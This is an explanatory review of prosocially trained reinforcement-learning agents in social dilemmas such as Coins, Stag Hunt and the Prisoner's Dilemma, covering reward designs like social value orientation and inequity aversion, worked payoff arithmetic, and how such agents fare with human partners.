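# How people fare with, and what they think of, AI partners trained to be prosocial

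## Social dilemmas, prosocial agents and the ways to measure a good partnership

A prosocially trained agent is a program that has learned to play a game from a reward that counts other players' gains, or the fairness of the split, as well as its own gains. Researchers build such agents for situations in which selfish learners do badly together. Much of the evidence that the training works comes from agents playing other agents, so whether it also benefits people who play with these agents has to be tested separately.

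### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so. *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review article in psychology, gives an example from Eugene, Oregon, where residents are asked during pollution alerts to cycle or walk instead of driving. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, whatever the neighbours do. But if they all drive, they are all worse off than if none of them had.

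Game theorists strip this down to two players with two actions each, cooperate and defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the conditions in terms of four payoffs. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma when

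- $R > P$ and $R > S$, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being the one who loses out;
- $2R > T + S$, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known case, involves both greed and fear. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use ($R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 4$, $S = 0$), defecting earns a player one more point whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Other dilemmas involve only one of these motives. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by cheating a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. A partner who reliably cooperates removes that fear, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the other player can still gain by defecting.

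Social dilemmas are a kind of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is not a mixed-motive game, because one side's win is the other's loss. Neither is Overcooked, a cooking game in which the players share one goal. In common-interest games like Overcooked, the hard part is coordination, and players don't have to wonder whose side their partner is on. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) observe in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* that most research on people playing with trained agents has used games of this kind.

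Real dilemmas also unfold over time, and single actions are not labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a matter of degree and as a property of a policy, the rule a player uses to choose its next action from what it sees. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. They measured defection by how often a player fired.

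### Prosocial reward and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) in return, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. Nobody shows it the right action. The obvious way for a designer to change its behaviour is to change the reward.

In prosocial training, the designer keeps the game's points the same but changes the reward the agent learns from, a technique known as reward shaping. The simplest version adds the partner's points to the agent's own. Others use an angle to set the weight on the partner's points, or penalise unequal earnings. An agent trained on the sum of both scores plays to increase that sum, but its score in the game still includes only its own points.

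Learning agents usually train by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. With a selfish reward, each copy faces a partner that is also selfish. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that training with a summed reward amounts to having a single super-agent control both players. This makes learning easier, but a fully trained prosocial agent may never have played with a partner inclined to exploit it.

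### Coins

The standard example in this field is Coins, a game from the same paper by Lerer and Peysakhovich. Two players, Red and Blue, move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

So a matching coin adds 1 to the pair's total, and a mismatching coin adds $1 - 2 = -1$. If the two players between them pick up $m$ matching and $x$ mismatching coins, then

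$$\text{joint score} = m - x,$$

and it makes no difference to the total who picked up which. Two players who ignore colour will take about as many of one kind as of the other and can expect a total of zero, a point also made in the description of the game in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for training several agents at once. Two players who keep to their own colour earn a point for every coin they collect.

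One player's own score is calculated differently, as all the coins that player picked up minus twice the number of coins in that player's colour that the partner took. Each coin a player picks up adds to their own score, so restraint can raise it only indirectly, by changing how the partner behaves.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in self-play under both rewards. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin; the agents with the summed reward learned to pick up only their own colour. The researchers then paired the trained agents in games of fixed length and averaged the scores over 1,000 games per pairing. They report the mixed pairing as differences from the other two, and simple arithmetic recovers the scores:

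| Pairing | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial with prosocial | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| Prosocial with selfish | −56 | 109 | 53 |
| Selfish with selfish | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R = 68$, $T = 109$, $S = -56$ and $P = 2$. The first row is impressive evidence for prosocial training, but it describes an agent playing with its own copy. A person might return the agent's restraint, and the pair would then score close to the first row, or the person might play like the selfish agent in the second row. The central question is whether a reward that helps agents when they play each other also helps the people who play with them.

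The identity $m - x$ holds only for these canonical payoffs. In two of their three studies with people, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. A matching coin is then worth 5 points to the pair (3 to the collector, 2 to the partner) and a mismatching coin 3 (all to the collector). They say that an equal shift preserves the dilemma. This is right for a mismatching coin that the partner would otherwise have picked up, since the pair gets 3 points instead of 5. It seems wrong for one that nobody else would have reached, because the collector now earns 3 points by taking it and the partner loses nothing.

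### What "help" can mean

Experiments with people record several different things, and a prosocial agent can look good on one and poor on another:

- the person's own points, which is usually what the person takes home money for (in the first study by McKee and colleagues, ten cents a point);
- the agent's points, which pay nobody;
- the joint outcome, the sum of the two;
- the person's cooperation rate, meaning how often the person cooperates or, in Coins, what share of the coins they pick up are their own colour;
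- the person's ratings of the partner, for instance how warm or how competent it seemed;
- the person's choice to play with the partner again, when something depends on the choice.

A person who plays with a prosocial agent and grabs everything, like the selfish agent in the table, earns 109 points instead of the 68 they would have earned under mutual restraint, but the joint score drops from 136 to 53. Judging the agent only by the person's own points would therefore make it look like an excellent partner, even though the partnership fails by the joint score.

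Whether the human partner's score or the joint score matters more depends on whether the agent is acting for someone else. In the laboratory, nobody is worse off when the agent's score falls to −56, so it is not obvious that the loss matters. If the agent were bargaining or driving for another person, that person would bear the loss, and the joint score would be the better measure. A study that reports only one of the two scores addresses only one of these situations.

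People may think well of a partner and still treat it badly. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma and also predicted what their partner would do. In nearly half the cases they expected cooperation and cooperated, and in around a quarter they expected defection and defected. Participants who expected cooperation but defected, and those who expected defection but cooperated, each made up roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases. A high cooperation rate is therefore not simply a measure of trust, and someone who exploits an agent may have understood that it was being nice. McKee and colleagues quote participants who took coins from a gentle agent and felt bad about it.

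Asking people which partner they prefer is easy, but their answer has no consequences for them, and they may shade it towards what they think the experimenter hopes to hear. In their third study, McKee and colleagues therefore let each participant play one game with an agent and then choose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone, with the bonus still depending on the score. Economists call what people say they prefer a stated preference and what they choose a revealed preference. Biologists call the latter partner choice.

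Even when people actually choose whether to play with an agent or alone, their choice depends on the game's payoffs. Under the canonical rules of Coins, the coins a partner collects never add to the person's score. The best partner can only avoid lowering it, so someone who cared only about points would have little reason to play with one. Under the shifted payoffs used in the third study, the person gains 2 points for every matching coin the agent collects, so playing with the agent can be worthwhile. A decision to play alone could therefore reflect either dislike of the agent or a calculation about points, and telling which requires both the ratings and the scores.

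### Warmth and competence

The ratings in these studies come from a long line of research on how people judge each other. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people who meet a stranger need to find out whether the stranger intends good or ill, and whether the stranger can act on that intention. They call the first judgment warmth, which includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and the second competence, which includes intelligence and skill.

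The idea goes back at least to 1946, when the psychologist Solomon Asch gave students lists of adjectives describing a person. Replacing "warm" with "cold" in the list changed the students' whole impression of the person. As Fiske and colleagues retell it, an intelligent person seems wise if warm and sly if cold. Later researchers asked students to sort 64 traits by which ones go together in the same person, and the answers fell along two dimensions, one social and one intellectual.

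People seem to judge warmth before competence. They recognise words for warmth faster than words for competence, and when they see a face for a tenth of a second, trustworthiness is the trait they judge most reliably. Warmth also counts for more in their overall impression, with a weight of 0.58 against 0.42 for competence in one study of 200 trait words that Fiske and colleagues cite. Their explanation is that warmth mainly affects other people, while competence mainly benefits the person who has it, so the person judging has more at stake in the other's intentions.

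McKee and colleagues cite research that found people also judge animals, companies and robots by warmth and competence, and they built their questionnaire on it. After a game, participants rated on five-point scales how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" the other player was. The warmth score is the average of the first two ratings, and the competence score is the average of the last two. A trained agent has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but its reward plays a similar role. In Coins, a person can look for clues to that reward in which coins the agent passes over, and for clues to its skill in how quickly it reaches the others. These clues can mislead, since an agent that leaves the person's coins alone because it moves badly looks much like one that avoids them because of its reward.

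The evidence mostly suggests that people want as much warmth as possible in an AI partner. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* covers six studies of whether people say they would work with an AI system. Warmth was more consistently associated with willingness than competence was. The association with competence was positive in some studies, absent in others and negative in one. Participants rated these qualities after stating their willingness, so their decision may have influenced the ratings rather than the reverse.

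Mixed-motive games give another reason to doubt that competence always attracts. Fiske and colleagues note that an enemy's competence can matter more than a friend's. In Coins, a skilful selfish agent reaches more of the person's coins, and the person loses 2 points for each one it takes, so a clumsy selfish agent is a better partner. A skilful prosocial agent deprives the person of, at most, the coins they might have taken from it.

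## What prosocial rewards achieve when agents play only with agents

The two main designs for a prosocial reward borrow from older models of how people treat each other. One, from psychology, gives a fixed weight to what other players earn. The other, from economics, reduces the reward when earnings are unequal. Agents with either kind of reward have cooperated in games where selfish learners fail to, mostly when their partners had the same kind of reward.

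### Weighting the partner's points

Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle, $\theta$, that sets how much an agent's reward depends on what others earn. In the version that McKee and colleagues built into their Coins agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta .$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of points the agent has just received, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of what the other players have just received. With two players, that average is the partner's points. The formula is a vector projection. If the agent's points are plotted on the horizontal axis and the partner's on the vertical axis, $U_i$ is how far the plotted point falls along a line from the origin at angle $\theta$.

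At 0° the partner's points don't count, so the agent is selfish. At 45° the sine and cosine are both 0.707, so $U_i$ is 0.707 times the sum of the two players' points. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a 45° agent has the same goal as an agent that learns from the summed score.

Under the standard rules of Coins, a matching coin is worth $\cos\theta$ to the agent. A mismatching coin, which also makes the partner lose 2 points, is worth $\cos\theta - 2\sin\theta$.

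| Angle | Value of a matching coin | Value of a mismatching coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20° | 0.940 | 0.256 |
| 26.6° | 0.894 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | −0.707 |

A mismatching coin stops being worth taking when $\cos\theta = 2\sin\theta$, or $\tan\theta = 1/2$. Above about 26.6°, the agent does better to leave the partner's coins alone. This assumes that nobody would otherwise have picked up the coin. If the partner would have taken it, the partner also misses out on 1 point, and the threshold drops to $\tan\theta = 1/3$, or about 18.4°. In theory, then, an agent needs much less than equal concern for its partner to play Coins well.

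Learning to play that way is harder. McKee and colleagues trained selfish (0°) and prosocial (45°) agents in self-play for 50 million steps, or 100,000 games of 500 steps. About 39 coins appear in an average training game, so the joint score can't go much above 39. At regular points in training, they ran 100 test games between copies of each agent. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid mismatching ones, and their joint score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid mismatching ones, and their joint score rose markedly.

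An agent that passes over half the coins has to walk further to the next one, so it should collect somewhat fewer. The slower learning probably has to do with noise, since a prosocial agent's reward goes up and down with everything its partner picks up, and the agent did not influence most of that.

McKee and colleagues also tested the trained agents with a "trembling hand", a module that replaces some of an agent's moves with random ones. The more random moves they added, the fewer coins both kinds of agent collected. The prosocial agents also picked up mismatching coins by mistake more often, which lost their partners points despite the prosocial reward.

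### One prosocial learner in a Stag Hunt

Both players in those training games had the same reward. An earlier paper, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), studied what a designer can achieve by changing only one of two learners. It used Stag Hunt, where the only reason not to cooperate is fear that the partner won't. Two players who hunt together get $h$ each, and a player who hunts alone gets $g$. A player who forages gets $c$ if the other hunts and $m$ if the other forages too, with $h > c \geq m > g$.

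Suppose a player believes that the partner will hunt with probability $p$. Hunting pays at least as well as foraging when $ph + (1-p)g \geq pc + (1-p)m$, which means that $p$ must be at least

$$p^* = \frac{m-g}{(h-c)+(m-g)} .$$

Peysakhovich and Lerer set $h = 2$ and $c = m = 1$ in their simulations and varied $g$. When $g = -2$, for example, $p^*$ is 0.75, so a selfish player hunts only when at least 75 per cent sure that the partner will hunt. If both players start out less sure than that, both forage, each sees the other foraging, and their confidence falls further.

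Suppose one player instead weighs both players' payoffs equally, an SVO of 45°. Hunting together is still worth 2 to this player and foraging together 1. When only one of them hunts, the average payoff is $(-2+1)/2 = -0.5$, whichever of them it is. Foraging is no longer safe for the prosocial player, who now counts the partner's loss from hunting alone. The same calculation now gives $p^* = 0.375$, so the prosocial player will hunt on much weaker evidence that the partner will too, and this gives the selfish partner a reason to hunt as well.

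Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that this holds for every two-player, two-action game of this form. The more either player cares about the other, the wider the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of the simple game, one prosocial learner worked almost as well as two.

The result weakened as the games grew. With five players on a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but when all the players were connected to each other, a single player had little influence. In a game where the group's payoff depends on whoever makes the least effort, even five prosocial players coordinated badly. One prosocial learner made little difference in a grid version where the stag chases the nearest player, because learners who are still exploring rarely step on the stag at the same time.

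The argument also holds only if the partner learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that an agent does better to stay selfish if its partner won't adapt enough to start hunting, and that in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

### Penalising unequal earnings

At 45°, a split of 10 points and 0 is worth exactly as much as a split of 5 and 5. Inequity aversion makes the split itself matter. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people in one-off games. They adapted it to games that unfold over time. With $N$ players, agent $i$ learns at step $t$ from

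$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0).$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the agent's points at that step, and $e_i^t$ and $e_j^t$ are running scores for the agent and another player $j$. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for being behind others, and $\beta_i$ sets the penalty for being ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Dividing by $N-1$ averages each penalty over the other players.

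The running scores are what make the formula usable over time. Each one is

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t ,$$

so that old points fade at a rate set by $\gamma$, the discount the agent applies to future reward, and $\lambda$, a second number that the designer chooses. Suppose that one player eats an apple and another eats one a step later. Comparing only the points from the current step would make the first player look a full point behind at the second step, although they have eaten the same amount. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the running scores at that step are 0.9 and 1, and the gap is only 0.1.

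Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The small guilt penalty adds up because it recurs at every step until the running score has faded. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$ again, an apple that puts an agent 1 point ahead of everyone else brings a total penalty of $0.05 + 0.045 + \dots = 0.5$, half of what the apple was worth.

They tested groups of five in two games that later researchers have often reused. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and if players strip a patch bare, it never recovers. In both games, a player can spend 1 point to fine another player 50.

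Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups made up entirely of guilty agents earned a high total return, with two of the five agents doing large amounts of cleaning. Envy had no such effect there, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining players who took too many. Each fine destroys 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues describe the group's losses as huge.

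Both effects seem to depend more on timing than on a general sense of fairness. Eating the last apple in a patch gives an agent an immediate reward but does its damage later, and learning agents are bad at linking the damage to the eating. The penalty arrives immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared.

In smaller tests, guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to a player who had none, while envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it. "Inequity-averse" can therefore describe an agent that gives things away or one that destroys them, depending on the weights. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and they succeeded only in groups of other guilty agents.

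### Mixed populations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought SVO into this line of work and moved away from groups of identical agents. In their original version of SVO, $\theta$ is a target for the ratio between the agent's reward and everyone else's, and the agent is penalised for missing it. A 45° agent of this kind aims for equal earnings. It would be penalised for a split of 10 and 0 but not for a split of 5 and 5, while the projection formula gives both splits the same score. Two papers on "45° agents" can therefore describe agents with different goals, and the earlier kind is closer to an inequity-averse agent.

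In two mixed-motive games, the 2020 study compared populations in which all agents had the same angle with populations in which the angles varied. The varied populations produced a wider range of behaviour, and agents trained in them learned policies that performed and generalised better than those of agents trained in uniform populations. This is encouraging for building agents that can cope with unfamiliar partners, although the partners here differed only in their angle, which the researchers set.

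### Later designs

Newer work has mostly tried to fix particular faults in these rewards. A fault of the summed reward is that it can leave one player doing all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into one formula. For two players with positive future returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, it is

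$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight on the agent's own return is $a$, and $\rho$ sets how much equality matters. At $\rho = 1$, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, unequal returns are worth less. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, returns of 8 and 2 are worth about 4.2, while returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5.

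Wei and colleagues tested the combined reward in a two-player version of Cleanup where attempts to clean fail half the time. Both agents ended up cleaning in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents. When agents learned from the average of both players' points, which is the same as the 45° SVO reward except for scale, one cleaned while the other ate in all ten runs. Each pair earned 0.31 points per step with the combined reward, 0.18 with the averaged reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion. With a reliable cleaning tool, the number of runs in which both agents cleaned dropped from 9 to 6 of 10. Wei and colleagues also report gains in Harvest, but this evidence is weak because it comes from one random seed per method.

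Unconditional concern for others also leaves an agent open to exploitation. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having each agent give away a share of its reward. The share depends on how much better the partner's latest action was for the agent than the actions the agent had expected, and is zero if the action was worse. In the paper's mathematical analysis of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents cooperate more than half the time.

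All the SVO and inequity-averse agents described so far learn from other players' true rewards, and those of Hughes and colleagues also see everyone's running score while they play. These rewards and scores are rarely available outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies that model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the true rewards in the usual formulas.

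In Cleanup with five agents, the estimated rewards were good enough to sustain cooperation. The most productive agents in the study knew the true rewards and had a simple concern for others' gains. Together they collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest of the five earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. When agents instead had estimated rewards, inequity aversion and a forecast of what each agent would earn later, each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group collected only about 12 per cent fewer. The second arrangement is much better for a partner who might be one of the cleaners, even though its joint score is lower.

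The method has limits. When each agent could see only the part of the map around it, the forecast became misleading and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, the agents shared out the apples without regard to this difference under every version of the reward.

Their results also cast some doubt on the older ones. In a seven-player version of Harvest, they trained inequity-averse agents on true rewards, following Hughes and colleagues, and the group's total score was −1,935 points. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fined each other. This suggests that envy, which kept the apples growing in one set-up, can lead to heavy losses for the whole group in a similar one. It isn't a failed replication, because the learning algorithm, the map and the group size all differed from the 2018 experiments.

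In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) studied how agents' behaviour shifts when they give weight to the rewards of particular neighbours in a network, such as those in the same closed triangle. Changing which neighbours counted changed how often agents fined others in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Gao and Ventresca don't claim to have resolved the dilemmas.

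These recent designs have been tested with other programs but not yet with people. Wei and colleagues argue that social preferences matter for people's sense of trust in agents, but they measured apples, cleaning and equality between two programs. Mohamed and colleagues name mixed groups of people and machines as a future use. Gao and Ventresca trained and observed only learning agents. By contrast, McKee and colleagues asked people to play Coins with agents trained on the projected SVO reward.

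### Partners that the experimenter built

The researchers trained every player in these simulations, usually with the same altered reward as its partners. The doubt about the self-play scores in Coins therefore applies to most of these results too. Hughes and colleagues make a related objection, that agents trained on a group's total reward overfit to the co-players they trained with.

The choice of settings adds to the problem because researchers try many values of $\theta$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\rho$ and keep those that work best with the partners in that simulation. The selfish opponents in these studies are artificial too, since they are rewarded only for their own points. A person might be more generous, or quicker to notice that the agent never retaliates. The Coins agents had 100,000 games to get used to each other, whereas a person may play with an agent for a minute.

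## What to expect when only one of two partners is trained to be prosocial

The effect of replacing a selfish agent with a prosocial one has two parts. The direct part is that the agent stops harming the person it plays with, which helps even if the person plays exactly as before. The response part is that the person may start to play differently, by returning the agent's restraint or taking advantage of it, which can be good or bad for the pair.

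Let $V(h,a)$ be a score, either the person's or the joint one, when the person plays in manner $h$ and the agent in manner $a$. If the person plays $h_s$ with the selfish agent $s$ and $h_p$ with the prosocial agent $p$, the total change is

$$V(h_p,p)-V(h_s,s)=\underbrace{V(h_s,p)-V(h_s,s)}_{\text{direct part}}+\underbrace{V(h_p,p)-V(h_s,p)}_{\text{response part}}.$$

Self-play can't show how much of a gain comes from training only one partner to be prosocial, because a new reward changes both players at once. Lerer and Peysakhovich's mixed pairing in the game Coins gives a rough idea. Making one of two selfish agents prosocial raised the joint score from 4 to 53, and making the other prosocial as well raised it to 136. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on the partner changing too. A designer can train the agent but not the person it plays with, so that share of the gain is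 uncertain with human partners.

### Ten coins of each colour

We can work out the direct effect in a small version of Coins. Suppose 10 red and 10 blue coins appear, the person plays Red, and the agent plays Blue. A greedy player goes for every coin, while a considerate player goes only for coins of their own colour. If both players go for the same coins, they split them evenly. The scores below are calculated from the canonical rules and are not experimental results.

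| Person | Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Prosocial | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| Considerate | Greedy | −5 | 15 | 10 |
| Considerate | Prosocial | 10 | 10 | 20 |

For example, a greedy person playing with a prosocial agent collects all 10 red coins and half of the blue ones. The agent takes no red coins, so the person loses no points. The agent gets 5 points for the blue coins it collects but loses 10 for those the person takes.

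Replacing a greedy agent with a prosocial one gives the person 15 more points and the pair 10 more, however the person plays. The person collects 5 more red coins and avoids the 10-point loss from a greedy agent taking them. The number of coins is realistic, since a one-minute game in McKee and colleagues' experiments with people had about 18, judging by the size of the room and the rate at which coins appear. At ten cents a point, as in their first study, the person's direct gain would be worth a little under $1.50 a game.

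In the canonical game, if a greedy person responds to the prosocial agent by becoming considerate, the person loses 5 points, the agent gains 15 and the joint score rises by 10. Because the agent never retaliates, the person gets nothing in return for this restraint, but the agent gains three points for each one the person gives up.

These numbers assume that the person and the agent each win half of the coins they both go for. If the agent instead wins a share $q$ of those coins, the direct part is $30q$ points for the person and $20q$ for the pair. For a fast agent that wins 80 per cent of them, that is 24 points for the person and 16 for the pair. The direct part grows with $q$, so prosocial training should matter most in skilful agents.

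Adding 2 points to every payoff, as McKee and colleagues did in their later studies, doesn't change these comparisons as long as the players collect all 20 coins. Each player then gets 40 more points. But if a slow prosocial agent leaves coins uncollected, both players miss the extra points for those coins, and the agent's advantage shrinks.

### Why the kind of prosocial reward matters

Two agents can behave alike toward a considerate partner but very differently toward a greedy one. A Prisoner's Dilemma shows this more clearly than Coins. The payoffs are $T = 37$, $R = 30$, $P = 17$ and $S = 0$, which *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used for games between people and a chatbot. The next table gives the value of each action to the agent under three rewards, again by simple arithmetic. The summed reward represents an SVO of 45°, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula represents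 inequity aversion.

| Agent's reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 30 | 37 | 0 | 17 |
| Sum of both players' points | 60 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Inequity-averse | 30 | $37 - 37\beta$ | $-37\alpha$ | 17 |

When the agent is rewarded for the sum of both players' points, it does better to cooperate whatever its partner does. Even with a defector, cooperating yields 37 joint points, against 34 for defecting. The agent therefore always cooperates, and a selfish person can exploit it to earn 37 points instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating. Compared with mutual defection, the person gains 20 points and the agent loses 17, so the pair gains only 3, and the person's direct gain is almost entirely a transfer from the agent.

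The inequity-averse agent is a conditional cooperator, meaning it cooperates only with partners who cooperate, if its weight on being ahead, $\beta$, is high enough. Defecting on a cooperator puts it 37 points ahead and incurs a penalty of $37\beta$, so cooperating is better when $30 > 37 - 37\beta$, or when $\beta$ exceeds $7/37$ (about 0.19). If it cooperates with a defector, it gets nothing and incurs a penalty for being behind, so it defects whatever its weight on being behind, $\alpha$. The threshold for $\beta$ is well above the 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues used, because the penalty here applies only once.

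An SVO agent with moderate concern for its partner can still protect itself against a defector. In this game, an SVO agent cooperates with a cooperator if $\tan\theta > 7/30$ (θ above about 13°), but with a defector only if $\tan\theta > 17/20$ (θ above about 40°). Between those angles, it is a conditional cooperator too. An agent that weighs both players equally (θ = 45°) cooperates even with a defector, which leaves it open to exploitation.

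In a single round where both players choose at the same time, the agent can only act on what it expects the person to do. A selfish person gains by defecting whatever the agent does. An inequity-averse agent that expects this will also defect, and both get 17, as they would if the agent were selfish. If the agent instead sees the person's choice before making its own, cooperating earns the person 30 and defecting earns 17, so even a selfish person should cooperate.

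### Repeated play with a conditional partner

Repetition also lets the agent react. The standard example of a reactive strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. A person who always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner can expect $30/(1-\delta)$ points in total. A person who always defects gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an expected total of $37 + 17\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating pays at least as well when

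$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{37-30}{37-17} = \frac{7}{20}.$$

The threshold is the same for tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With $\delta = 0.8$, the value that Anwar and Georgalos chose, a game lasts five rounds on average, and cooperation clears the threshold easily. The expected totals, worked out from the payoffs, are:

| Agent's strategy | Person's strategy | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint score |
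|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 185 | 0 | 185 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperate | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Grim trigger | Always defect | 105 | 68 | 173 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 85 | 85 | 170 |

A person who cares only about points does best with the unconditional cooperator, earning 185 by defecting throughout. With grim trigger, the same person does best by cooperating, which earns them 35 fewer points but brings the joint score to 300 instead of 185. The difference matters in practice because some people do exploit machines they expect to be kind.

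The conditional agent raises the joint score only if the person responds by cooperating. If the person defects regardless, the pair scores slightly less than it would with an agent that always cooperates (173 points versus 185). Grim trigger defects in every round after the person's first defection, so a single careless move ends cooperation permanently.

More forgiving strategies can also support cooperation if the game is likely to continue. Anwar and Georgalos describe strategies that depend only on the previous round and sometimes cooperate after only one player defected. One cooperates with probability $10/17$ if the partner defected and always cooperates if it was the defector. It requires $\delta$ to be at least $17/30$, or about 0.57. Another, which cooperates with the same probability whichever player defected, requires $\delta$ to be at least $24/37$, or about 0.65.

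But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can gain by cooperating alone. An agent that is willing to cooperate may still end up in a bad partnership if the person expects it to defect or can't tell what it is doing.

### Habits learned in self-play

These calculations assume that the agent pursues its reward sensibly with any partner. But an inequity-averse agent trained only with cooperative copies of itself has never practiced dealing with a defector, and its reward alone won't make it respond well to one.

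Prosocial Coins agents may have a milder version of this problem. A prosocial copy leaves the agent's coins alone, so the agent loses little by collecting them late, but a greedy person will take them first. Each coin lost this way lowers the joint score by 2, because a matching pick-up (+1) becomes a mismatching one (−1).

The clearest evidence on these habits comes from common-interest games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play worked well in competitive games like Go but might fail in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In the paper's example, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. When the players share a score, the agent assumes its partner will make the best move, and a mistake leaves them both with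 1 point instead of the expected 8.

One study paired people with AI agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents had trained by playing with copies of themselves or in a small population of other agents. Others had trained with a model of human play built from recordings of people playing together. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. Those whose agent had trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. They did clearly better in three kitchens and about as well as people with the best other type of agent in the remaining two.

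The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The differences were smaller with people than with a simulated person, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned to work around the agents, a purely cooperative response. If so, a simulated partner that never adapts can make an agent look worse than it would with people.

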